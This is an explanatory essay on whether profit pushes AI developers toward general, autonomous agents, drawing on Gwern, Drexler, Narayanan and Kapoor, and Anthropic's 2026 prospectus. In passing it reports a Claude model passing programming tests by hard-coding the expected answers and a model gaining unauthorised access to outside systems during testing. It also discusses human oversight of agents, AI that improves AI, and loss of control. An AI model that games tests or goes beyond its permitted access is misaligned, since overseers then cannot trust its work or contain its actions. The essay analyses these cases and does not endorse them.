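# Do commercial incentives push AI developers toward building systems that threaten their own business?

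## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These developers raise money from investors, sell access to their models and hope to make a profit. Each generation of models can do a wider range of work with less supervision. People who study the industry disagree about whether the pursuit of profit leads developers toward or away from systems that could damage the developers themselves.

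Firms do not normally invest in products they think might ruin them, so the possibility that AI developers are doing so needs explaining. Developers do not hide this possibility. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus (form S-1), which an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic wrote of both an "age of miracles" and "existential risks to society". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, called the document slightly surreal at times.

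A developer might build a system that threatens its own business for several ordinary reasons. Managers may think the danger is small. They may expect a rival to build the same thing anyway, so that holding back would not protect them. The harm may fall mostly on other people, or the people in charge may care about something else more than profit. Which explanation fits depends on the danger and the kind of system the developer is building.

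### Generality and autonomy

A general-purpose system is a single AI system that can do a wide range of intellectual work, such as drafting a contract, translating it and writing the software that files it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such systems with those specialised for one function or domain. It also distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which is the model together with the interface, filters and tools that turn it into a product. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is a system.

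Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, so the system must also act by itself and is judged on work that somebody pays for. A system that only answered questions, even if it could answer any question as well as an expert, might meet the first definition but not OpenAI's.

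Autonomy is separate from generality. An autonomous agent pursues a task over many steps and acts without a person approving each one. A supervised tool advises or produces drafts while a person decides and acts. A stock-trading program can be autonomous but very narrow, while a chatbot that drafts anything for anyone can be general but entirely supervised. The same model can often serve in both roles. It becomes an agent partly through the permissions the customer grants and partly through the software around it, which Bengio and colleagues call scaffolding. Scaffolding lets a model plan ahead and use other programs. So a developer chooses how much autonomy to sell both when it trains a model and when it designs a product.

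### Five threats to a developer

A general-purpose system could threaten the company that makes it in at least five ways.

1. It displaces products that the firm already sells. A developer with a million subscribers to a coding assistant releases a general agent that writes the same code for less, and the subscribers cancel.
2. Rivals copy it and prices collapse. Six months after the launch a competitor publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run, and customers move to whichever host runs it most cheaply.
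3. It acts outside the firm's control and causes losses. An agent breaks into a hospital's network in the course of some unrelated task, and the developer faces lawsuits and cancelled contracts.
4. It removes the income of the people who ultimately pay. Employers replace so many office staff with agents that households buy less, and the employers, now selling less themselves, cut the budgets from which they were paying the developer.
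5. It takes decisions away from managers and owners, or leads the state to do so. Executives approve whatever the system recommends because they can no longer check it, or a government decides that the system is a military asset and takes charge of the company.

A firm can have a strong reason to avoid one of these losses and almost none to avoid another. The strength of the reason depends on how much of the loss the firm itself would bear and whether it could avoid the loss by not building the system.

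When a firm's new product displaces its old one, the firm bears the whole loss, which gives it a reason to hold back. Economists call this the replacement effect. But the new product threatens the business only if it earns less than the old one. AI developers constantly replace their own products. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less, so replacing last year's model is normal business for the company.

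Economists call it commoditisation when rival products become interchangeable and price competition removes most of the profit. This prospect makes an expensive new model a worse investment, but a firm that doesn't build one is still at risk, because its older products would face the same cheaper competitor. A developer that fears being copied has reason to guard its methods, move quickly or tie customers in, none of which means building a less capable system.

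Loss of control brings in two further terms. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Limited liability is the rule that owners can lose no more than they invested, however large the harm their firm causes. Suppose that a developer worth $1 trillion is considering a release that would add $15 billion to its profits but has a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing $3 trillion of damage. The owners can lose only their $1 trillion, so the risk costs them $10 billion on average, and the release looks worth making. Counting all the damage, the risk costs $30 billion on average, twice what the firm gains. (The figures are invented, and the example assumes that courts would make the firm pay everything it has.) The developer still has a substantial reason for care, but it is a third of the size it ought to be. Actual cases so far are much smaller. For example,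 Nolan reported that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing.

A developer bears an even smaller share of the harm when the harm is to customers' incomes. For example, an employer might pay a developer $10 million a year for agents and dismiss staff who earned $50 million. If the staff would have spent $40 million of that, one cent of every dollar spent in the economy eventually reaches AI developers, and this developer has a quarter of the market, it would lose $100,000 a year in sales and gain $10 million. Shops, landlords and other sellers would lose nearly all the rest of the $40 million, minus whatever the employer spends from its savings. A single developer would therefore have little reason to refuse the sale, even if it were convinced that many such sales would shrink the economy. It would have more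 reason to refuse if AI took a much larger share of all spending.

People with a stake in a firm can have different interests in whether AI systems take over decisions from humans. Shareholders might welcome a system that replaces expensive executives and raises profits, while the executives might not. A state takeover would hurt both groups and would probably target whichever developer was ahead, which is a reason, perhaps a weak one, not to be ahead.

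### How developers earn and spend

Developers make money in three main ways. A subscription costs a fixed monthly sum for use up to some limit. Usage fees depend on the number of tokens processed. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) defines a token as a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. A business that connects the developer's model to its own software pays for the tokens it sends and receives. Advertising brings in revenue from users who pay nothing themselves.

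The mix of revenue differs from firm to firm. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying usage fees. OpenAI depends more on consumers, who supplied about half of its revenue, with businesses supplying the other half. 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the news site The Information, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, of whom nearly 100 million paid, and its advertising revenue at $1 billion a year. How a firm charges affects how much it wants customers to use its models, because each extra token brings in revenue under usage fees but only adds to the firm's costs under a flat subscription.

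Developers also use their own models, including some they don't sell, to write code and do research. This internal use brings in no payment, and its return comes later, as a better or cheaper next model. Some developers may come to value it more than sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and noted the company's claim that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

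Most of the cost of an AI system comes before the first customer. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Once the model exists, answering one more customer takes a little chip time and electricity. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on research and development. The research and development figure must cover more than computing, since the company's entire compute and infrastructure expense in those months was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

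The $2.4 billion was spent against revenue of $16.3 billion, so each dollar of sales cost about 15 cents to serve. The other 85 cents went toward costs that would have been much the same with half the customers, which makes the business very profitable when sales grow. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, noted that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing, including training, rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The same cost structure makes falling prices dangerous. If Anthropic had charged half as much in those six months and usage had stayed the same, its revenue would have been about $8.1 billion, leaving $5.7 billion after the cost of serving to cover a research bill of $9.7 billion. Customers would have had to use about 70% more to close the gap, before the company paid for sales staff or anything else. Such price cuts are possible. The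 Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) listed "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery.

Even the cost of serving customers is hard to reduce at short notice. Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that must pay for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. Kahn found that its commitments to cloud providers total at least $475 billion, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) estimates that the company's annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. A developer in this position needs a great deal of new demand soon, and that need bears on every later argument about which kinds of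 system it will choose to sell.

### The firm, the industry and society

A choice that benefits one developer may harm developers as a group, and harm to the group may benefit the public. In a price war, the firm that cuts first may win customers, but the industry as a whole earns less and the public gets cheaper AI. A developer that pauses development alone loses ground to the others. If all of them pause together, none loses ground, but customers wait longer for any benefits of the next models. Mowshowitz took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would support a slower pace across the industry but would not slow down alone, and a company can consistently hold both positions.

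The good of the firm also doesn't always mean profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, through a share that carries no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. The people who make decisions are therefore not entirely the same as those who stand to lose money, though only evidence can show how much these arrangements change the company's behaviour.

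Many disagreements about incentives in AI are about whose interest is at issue. The profit position is that a single developer earns most by selling general, autonomous systems, because it can charge something closer to a salary than to a software licence for a system that does a whole job. The customer position is that buyers pay for reliable services with clear limits and a person in charge, so a developer seeking revenue will build those rather than more dangerous systems. The rivalry position is that developers as a group would be better off if none of them built the more dangerous systems, but each builds them because it expects to lose even more if a competitor does so first. The belief position is that the people who run the leading companies want AGI for what they think it will do for the world, or for their own place in it, and value revenue mainly because it pays for the work.

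## The case that profit favours general, autonomous systems

People who argue that profit favours general, autonomous systems point first to the size of the market. A company that sells AI labour can compete for its customers' payrolls, which are much larger than their software budgets. They also argue that one general model can serve many markets, that agents outperform supervised tools, and that a developer whose AI speeds up its own research can pull away from its rivals. Some of these arguments favour generality and others favour autonomy, and a developer could accept one set without the other.

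### The wage bill

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, opposes building AGI. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that companies want it because only AGI can replace workers one for one, while weaker AI can make workers more productive and displace some of them. He adds that most companies avoid discussing this in public. Labour costs make up a substantial part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, so developers that captured even a fraction of that spending would collect trillions.

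Aguirre argues that employers won't spend thousands of dollars a year on a productivity tool for an employee, but will spend that much to replace the employee's labour. A buyer will pay at most what the purchase saves. Suppose an accounts clerk costs a firm $80,000 a year. A program that saves a tenth of the clerk's time is worth at most $8,000 a year to the firm, while a system that does the whole job is worth up to $80,000.

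The same reasoning gives a rough size for the whole market. If wages are half of the world economy, AI takes over a tenth of the work and developers charge 40% of the wages saved, they collect $2 trillion a year. These shares are guesses, chosen only to show the scale. By comparison, *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that Anthropic's revenue was roughly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Mowshowitz put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, nearly twelve years of revenue at the same rate. Spending commitments this large give a developer a strong reason to look beyond software budgets for revenue.

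However, the line between helping workers and replacing them is less sharp than Aguirre's argument suggests. Suppose a firm pays five clerks a total of $400,000 a year. If a supervised tool lets one clerk check and approve the work that five used to do, the firm saves $320,000. An autonomous agent that needs no clerk saves only $80,000 more. A developer could therefore compete for most of this firm's wage spending with a tool that still has a person approve everything.

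The result changes if checking takes half as long as doing the work by hand. The firm then needs two and a half clerks, so the tool saves $200,000 and removing the remaining staff saves another $200,000. The wage bill therefore gives developers a clear reason to build more capable systems, but a reason to build autonomous ones only where human review is expensive.

### One model for many tasks

Most of a model's cost comes before it has any customers. For a developer that wants a share of the wage bill, it is therefore more profitable to use one trained model for as many kinds of work as possible than to build a separate system for each.

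Suppose a general model costs $10 billion to build and earns $1 billion from each task customers use it for, after the cost of serving them. A narrow model for a single task costs $0.8 billion and earns $1.1 billion, because it does that task slightly better. With *n* tasks, the general model makes (*n* − 10) billion dollars in profit, and the narrow models together make 0.3*n* billion. The general model is more profitable when 0.7*n* is greater than 10, which happens at 15 or more tasks.

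| Number of tasks | Profit from one general model ($ billion) | Profit from separate narrow models ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 15 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 40 | 15 |

The general model is more profitable across 50 tasks, even though a specialist would do each of them better. A developer that expects to serve only a few markets should therefore build narrow systems, but one that hopes to cover most office work should build a general one.

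Generality also helps when nobody knows which tasks will find customers. As Aguirre puts it, a company with a general system doesn't have to choose a sector, because it can try all of them at once. Suppose there are 40 possible tasks, each with an even chance of attracting buyers. On average, a narrow model earns $0.55 billion and costs $0.8 billion, so building one for an untested market loses money. The general model attracts buyers for about 20 tasks and makes $10 billion. A specialist could wait to see where the demand was and build only for those markets, but by then the general model would already be on sale there.

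These results depend heavily on what a narrow model costs. If specialists could build one for $0.1 billion, each narrow model would make $1 billion, and the general model would never catch up. Costs could fall that far if specialists adapted someone else's general model, such as an open-weight one, instead of training their own from scratch. A developer would still have to build that general model, but the profit might go to others.

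Price competition would hurt the general model too, though perhaps less than narrow models. If it halved what every model earned per task, a narrow model would bring in $0.55 billion and still cost $0.8 billion, while the general model would break even at 20 tasks.

None of this requires autonomy, since a supervised chatbot spreads its training cost just as well as an agent does.

### Acting without waiting for people

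In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous researcher Gwern Branwen predicted that autonomous agents would outcompete AI tools on speed, cost and intelligence. He was answering a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that even very capable AI could work like Google Maps. The program would calculate and display the best plan, and a person would decide whether to carry it out.

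The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of a process becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times faster. If people take up half of a trading system's decision time, *p* is 0.5, and faster software can never make the whole system more than twice as fast.

Office work follows the same rule. Suppose that an AI system drafts a contract in 10 minutes and a lawyer checks it in 30. A new model drafts ten times as fast, but the total falls only from 40 minutes to 31. Removing the lawyer would have made the process four times as fast before the upgrade, and would make it 31 times as fast afterwards. As AI gets faster, removing the human reviewer therefore saves a larger share of the total time.

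Gwern's best example is advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program proposed moves and the human picked among them. By about 2007, Gwern writes, players increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes a slip of the mouse. Once human supervisors introduce more errors than they correct, an employer who pays for them gets worse results than the system would produce alone.

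Chess has clear rules and an undisputed winner, so it is easy to tell when the human has stopped helping. This is much harder with contracts, whose faults may not appear for years. In high-speed trading, the speed that makes trades profitable also leaves people little time to stop a failure. In 2012 faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern was not surprised, because a high-speed trader could not put many people between the program and the market and stay profitable.

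Automated traders are also narrow systems, and they tend to work within tight limits on what they may buy, sell and risk. Their success doesn't explain why a developer would combine autonomy with generality in one product. One possible reason is that customers want to hand over whole jobs, and most jobs involve many kinds of task. A bookkeeping agent that stopped whenever an invoice needed translating would cause the delays the customer bought it to avoid.

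The essay *Tools want to become agents* describes another route to autonomy. The best plan a tool can offer makes good use of the available resources, including the AI itself, so it may be to let the AI carry out the plan. A customer could follow this advice even if the developer never advertised an agent.

Gwern accepted that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents or stop it in some places. He still expected commercial pressure to favour agents unless they turned out to be considerably worse than tools. Market data would be needed to show how much more agents actually earn than tools.

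### Becoming more capable by acting

Gwern also made the more ambitious claim that agents would be better than tools even at answering questions, which is the tool's job, because a system learns more when it can choose what to learn from. A tool for finding drugs might train on a fixed list of chemical compounds and their known effects. An agent could pick the compound whose test result would be most informative, order the test, and choose the next compound based on the result. It could also decide how long to think about a hard case, which data to study and how to design its successor.

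Statisticians already know that making decisions as data arrive can greatly reduce the amount of data they need. Gwern points to medical trials in which researchers check results along the way, which can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. He also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and simply answer. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance, and doesn't account for the harm a wrong action could do to the customer or the developer.

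For several years after 2016, events seemed to favour the other side. The largest advances came from language models that learned to predict the next word in an enormous, fixed collection of text, without choosing their data or running experiments. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, based his objection to Gwern on this. He expects people to build agents and find them useful, and he doesn't insist on a human in every loop, but he claims that most of the intelligence comes from the large predictive model. By his account, about 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5 went into training the predictor, and a light layer on top turned it into a useful chatbot. If he is right, a developer that chose not to build agents would lose some sales, but its systems would be almost as intelligent.

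Barak's objection weakens Gwern's argument about intelligence, but not his argument about speed. It may even strengthen the commercial case for agents. If nearly all the cost lies in the predictor, a developer that already owns one can turn it into an agent cheaply, and so can its customers and competitors. The share of computation is also a poor measure of commercial value, since a small amount of extra training can determine whether a model is usable at all. In a later addition to the essay, Gwern took the success of prediction as support for his own view, since human writing is full of people pursuing goals and GPT-3 learned to imitate them from text alone.

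More recent experiments show what acting can add to a good predictor. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic gives to each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI system and must make the code run faster without breaking it. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 a later model, Mythos Preview, made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs would not speed up by the same amount.

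Zinner also reports an experiment in which researchers let a small model retry tasks it had failed, using different prompts, tools and rules, and then trained it on the attempts that succeeded. They tested it without the extra help on tasks that take several steps across different apps. Its success rate rose from about 40% to 62%, compared with 53% after standard training.

Both results support Gwern's claim that AI systems learn useful things by acting. But speeding up code and operating apps are tasks for agents, so neither result shows that an agent would give better legal or medical advice than a predictor of the same size. Prediction has supplied more of the systems' intelligence than Gwern expected, though his forecast of what companies would try to sell has been more accurate.

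By 2025 the leading companies were promoting agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, collected examples in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft built its annual developer conference around agents, and Google announced one that could watch a person do a task once and then plan similar tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares say companies are doing this because users want agents, investors are excited about them and building them makes business sense.

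These announcements are good evidence of what companies wanted to sell, but not of whether it made money. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, independently of any sales plans, that a model trained to succeed at harder problems will take more initiative, whether or not its developer wants it to. One of their examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Anthropic neither asked for this nor wanted it. If the pattern is general, a company that seeks only a more capable tool may still end up with something that behaves partly like an agent. However, the example shows a model exploiting a badly designed test, which is a fairly limited kind of initiative.

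### AI that improves AI

A developer can also profit from an autonomous system without selling it. If AI does the research that produces the next model, the developer with the best AI should improve its models fastest, and its lead should grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a progression from chatbots that supplied snippets of code to agents that work for hours and delegate to other agents. In the last stage, which the company calls "closing the loop", agents would build and train their own successors. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this stage and that reaching it was not inevitable.

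Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as showing that Anthropic's business depends on reaching that last stage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's statement in the filing that its models write much of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". So Anthropic already uses agents in the work that its future products depend on.

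A developer's lead in capability can grow even if its lead in time doesn't. Suppose two developers follow the same path, on which capability doubles every year, and one is six months behind. If the leader starts at 1, the follower starts at about 0.7. Three years later they are at 8 and about 5.7. The gap in capability has grown eightfold, but the follower is still six months behind. The delay grows only if the leader has an advantage that the follower won't have when it reaches the same point, such as more computing power or methods that stay secret.

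A developer that sells its best model may therefore help competitors do their research, while one that keeps the model for internal use gives up revenue. Anthropic appears to take the risk of helping competitors seriously. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents and how companies divide their computing power. Yet when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the company's progress in 2026, Anthropic removed details that it thought could speed up other developers, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

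METR's assessment is the best evidence on whether the process has begun. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. One Anthropic researcher described experiments that nobody used to attempt because each took a day or two to set up, but that took almost no time to set up with Mythos Preview.

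The estimate is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). A doubling also doesn't prove that the process is self-reinforcing. As Zinner points out, a much better research tool could produce a faster but steady pace. METR found no clear sign of continuous acceleration in its main index, though it thought that some of the evidence Anthropic had withheld made such acceleration more plausible.

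How much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing power (compute) to test their ideas, and that this extra compute explains much of the gain. He models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone then raises progress by about 46%, while doubling both raises it by 100%. After accounting for the growth in research compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

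If Tadepalli is right, better AI makes computing power more valuable, so a developer still needs money from customers or investors to pay for it. The two sources of profit would then reinforce each other, since revenue from agents buys the chips that help agents do research. A developer with excellent internal agents and little money could fall behind a richer rival whose agents were slightly worse.

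Anthropic itself expects more acceleration. Its safety policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI responsible for a substantial part of the increase. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected, not its current ones. Zinner notes that the filing leaves out which future models these are and how much they will speed up the work. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, observes that sceptics may see such passages as promotion, because a prospectus exists partly to sell shares. That is a fair reason to discount the forecast, but the researchers' accounts and METR's measurements don't depend on it.

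### Control and ownership of the gains

A developer profits from these systems only if it can direct them and keep part of what they earn. The fixed-cost argument depends little on control, since a general model that only answers questions can earn back its training cost. It does depend on prices staying high long enough to recover the $10 billion. Likewise, an employer would pay at most $80,000 to replace a clerk, and may keep most of the saving if several developers offer the same service.

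Gwern's argument about speed depends much more on control. The lawyer who spends 30 minutes on each contract would also notice a ruinous clause. Removing her is profitable only if the agent's mistakes cost less than her time, or if someone other than the buyer and the developer bears those losses. His argument about intelligence has the same weakness, because a system that chooses its own data and experiments gives its makers more decisions to check.

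Both conditions must hold longest for AI that improves AI, because the return comes from later models, which the developer must still control and rivals must not have copied. Anthropic has described in its filings how this could fail. It warned that misaligned models, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, could introduce flaws into the training of their successors. It also warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and in a November amendment it added that this had already happened. In the same amendment, according to IT之家, it promised not to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, even if that became technically possible. Keeping that promise could mean accepting the delay that Gwern expected competition to remove.

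Aguirre thinks that the assumption of control is wrong. He believes that companies and governments seek superhuman AI because they expect to wield the power it brings, but that no human institution could reliably control such a system. If he is right, a developer that captured the wage bill would not get to keep it. But a developer could still go ahead without being certain of control, as long as it thought that control was likely enough, and its owners' share of the possible loss small enough, for the expected gain to be worth the risk.

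## The case that customers want bounded, supervised services

A company that needs its contracts translated may have no use for a system that also decides what the company should do next. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed this idea into a theory of advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he called the practical incentives for building AGI agents "surprisingly weak". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, later reached a similar conclusion by considering how often AI systems make mistakes and the consequences of those mistakes.

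### Drexler's services model

Drexler used "AGI agent" to mean a single, opaque system that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world. His alternative was Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, with a limited purpose, budget and range of permitted actions. One might translate documents while another writes the software for new services. He intended "comprehensive" to mean the same as "general" in AGI, so customers who bought services would not give up any capability.

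Section 12 of the report disputes the belief that AGI agents are bound to appear. Some people expect AI that improves AI to become such an agent, but Drexler argued that AI research consists of ordinary tasks, such as designing a training method and testing the result, which specialised tools could do without any system rewriting itself. Others think an AGI agent would be so valuable that nobody could resist building one.

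He replies that buyers value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. Customers as a group will keep asking for new services, so the industry needs a general way to develop new abilities, which a set of AI development tools can provide. A customer who already has access to these services and tools gains nothing when a developer combines them into one self-directed agent.

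A customer who chose a single agent over separate services would also lose some protection. Engineers can test separate parts one at a time, reuse the ones that work and limit the information each part receives. They can also have competing systems check each other. For example, a client who orders a bridge design from one system can use another to look for faults in it. Drexler thought this would be harder with a single agent, whose goals might give it reasons to deceive its testers.

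He also argued that pushing an AI system to perform better on a bounded task tightens rather than loosens the limits on its behaviour, because any computing spent on something else is waste, and stronger optimisation removes waste. Well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". But this works only as well as the measure of performance does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests even though its task was bounded.

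Drexler argued that economic and military competition don't require AGI agents. He still expected scientific curiosity and long-standing ambitions to draw people to them, and he thought that AGI would probably arrive unless somebody actively prevented it.

### Oversight without delay

Gwern argued that human reviewers slow AI down, so competition would remove them. Section 24 of Drexler's report offers a reply, at least for AI research. People can participate by doing some of the work themselves, guide the research by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it and step in when something looks dangerous. Only participation has to slow the research down.

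Suppose an automated laboratory can run one experiment every ten minutes, or 144 a day. If a researcher must spend 20 minutes approving each one before it starts, each one takes 30 minutes in total and the laboratory runs only 48 a day. If she instead sets the goals on Monday and reads the results each evening while the experiments continue, it runs all 144, and she can still stop the programme.

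The evening check is enough only if nothing terrible can happen during the day. Drexler argued that basic research produces algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the outside world until someone builds an application with them. But research can affect the outside world before then. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security testing, and an evening check would have come too late to prevent it. Drexler also excluded applications from his argument because many act directly on the world and call for extensive human involvement. So Gwern's argument still applies to the lawyer who checks each contract.

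In Section 27, Drexler argued separately that people can keep making high-level decisions. He accepted that competition favours direct AI control of fast, "tactical" tasks such as missile guidance and financial trading. Strategic decisions allow more time, have higher stakes and often involve goals that people can't state precisely. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, he argued, it can also suggest excellent options and let a person choose. This need not delay the response, because people can choose in advance. American planners have revised nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for an immediate counterstrike. Similarly, a company's board could approve a pricing plan in January that lets an agent match a rival's price cut within seconds in June.

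Drexler expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority because giving up increasingly important decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. But an executive can keep that authority without making much of a choice. One with a persuasive adviser, for example, might approve the first option on every list. Drexler also warned that competition between advisory systems could reward advice that appeals to clients over advice that helps them.

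Executives also don't decide alone whether they keep their jobs. In *Comments on CAIS*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive once they can't improve on the AI's strategic advice. He expected firms to merge their narrow systems into one that runs the business, possibly with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. By his account, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other scenarios. Drexler also acknowledges in his report that more powerful people might remove a decision-maker they no longer trust. In a company, those people would be the shareholders.

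### General models and specialised products

Ngo also objected that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts. To write his comments on the report, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how one service would understand those ideas while another wrote about them. Many services would also need the same underlying abilities, so it would probably be cheaper to combine them in one system that could learn new tasks quickly. He argued that stronger services would be harder to make safe, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into something that could compete with a single agent.

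In *Book Review*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander found the report's services model mostly convincing. He compared AI to physical machines. The human body can run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than a body could. In 2019 Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo were separate systems too. But Alexander thought people would eventually feel pressure to build an agent if it could do more than a set of services.

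The objection becomes stronger if researchers find a single method that can learn almost any task. Drexler assumes that services will arrive first and leave little for a general agent to add. With a general learning method, a developer could build a general agent before anyone had built most of the services. The agent would offer benefits that no existing product did, so somebody would probably build it.

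Large language models went a long way toward such a method. OpenAI presented GPT-2 shortly after Drexler's report appeared, and over the next few years developers learned to train one large model on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks, an approach now known as the foundation model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, uses invented figures to show how this changes the economics. Suppose that automating any one task costs $1 trillion. Companies would start with the most profitable task and add others slowly. But if a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, while ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion instead of $10 trillion. A company that has paid to automate the first task then has good reason to automate nearly everything else, because each additional task costs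 only $1 billion.

Developers would still make specialised products. The essay points out that large general models cost more to run than small ones, so a developer will often adapt a model to one task and then compress it. Translation may need only a small model, while the work of a chief executive may need a very general one. But few firms can afford to train the base model, and any flaw in it may carry over to every product built from it.

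Drexler revisited his forecast after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had imagined separate systems for specialised services, and he acknowledged that a single general technology was now translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. He thought his framework still fitted, because developers were adapting general models to particular jobs through extra training and instructions. But he conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to develop them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent was worth more than a group of task-focused ones, and he attributed the ambition to build one partly to inertia and bragging rights.

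His forecast has therefore been more accurate about what customers buy than about what developers build. A law firm may want only a contract checker with strict limits. The firm's subscription still helps pay for a general model, which the developer can also sell as an agent to a less cautious customer or use for its own research. Demand for bounded services may limit how much autonomy the law firm buys, but it gives the developer no reason to stop building general models.

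### The cost of mistakes

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. By "normal" they mean that people can and should treat AI as a tool under human control. New capabilities affect the economy only after companies turn them into products and customers reorganise their work, and both steps take time. In August 2024, for example, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

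Mistakes are one reason for the delay. A tool from the health software company Epic appeared to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with high accuracy in testing. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the model relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of problem the capability-reliability gap. They predict that market forces will be the main reason companies keep people in control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

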